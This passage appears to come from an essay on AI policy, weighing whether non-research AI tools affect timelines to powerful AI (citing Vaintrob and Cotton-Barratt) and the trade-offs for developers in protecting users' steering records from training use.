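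Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt have a better answer for tools that lie outside AI research. A negotiation program might slightly shorten the time until powerful AI by adding to excitement about AI, or slightly lengthen it by drawing talented people away from other AI work. Either effect is probably small compared with the program's direct benefits, as it is for software that warns a doctor when two trials share patients. For tools that speed up AI research, Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt would weigh the benefit of having the tool earlier against what society could have done with the extra time before powerful AI. This is the right comparison, but people who disagree about the value of that time will reach opposite conclusions about the same tool.

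Developers could protect steering records by keeping them on the user's machine, or by promising in a contract not to train on them. But they would lose some of the data they need to improve the tool, and a competitor that kept all its records might offer a better one. Developers can already train agents without such records when a program can check the result, as with most code. The records are most valuable for work that has no automatic test, such as deciding which trials to trust, which is also the work people have the best chance of keeping.
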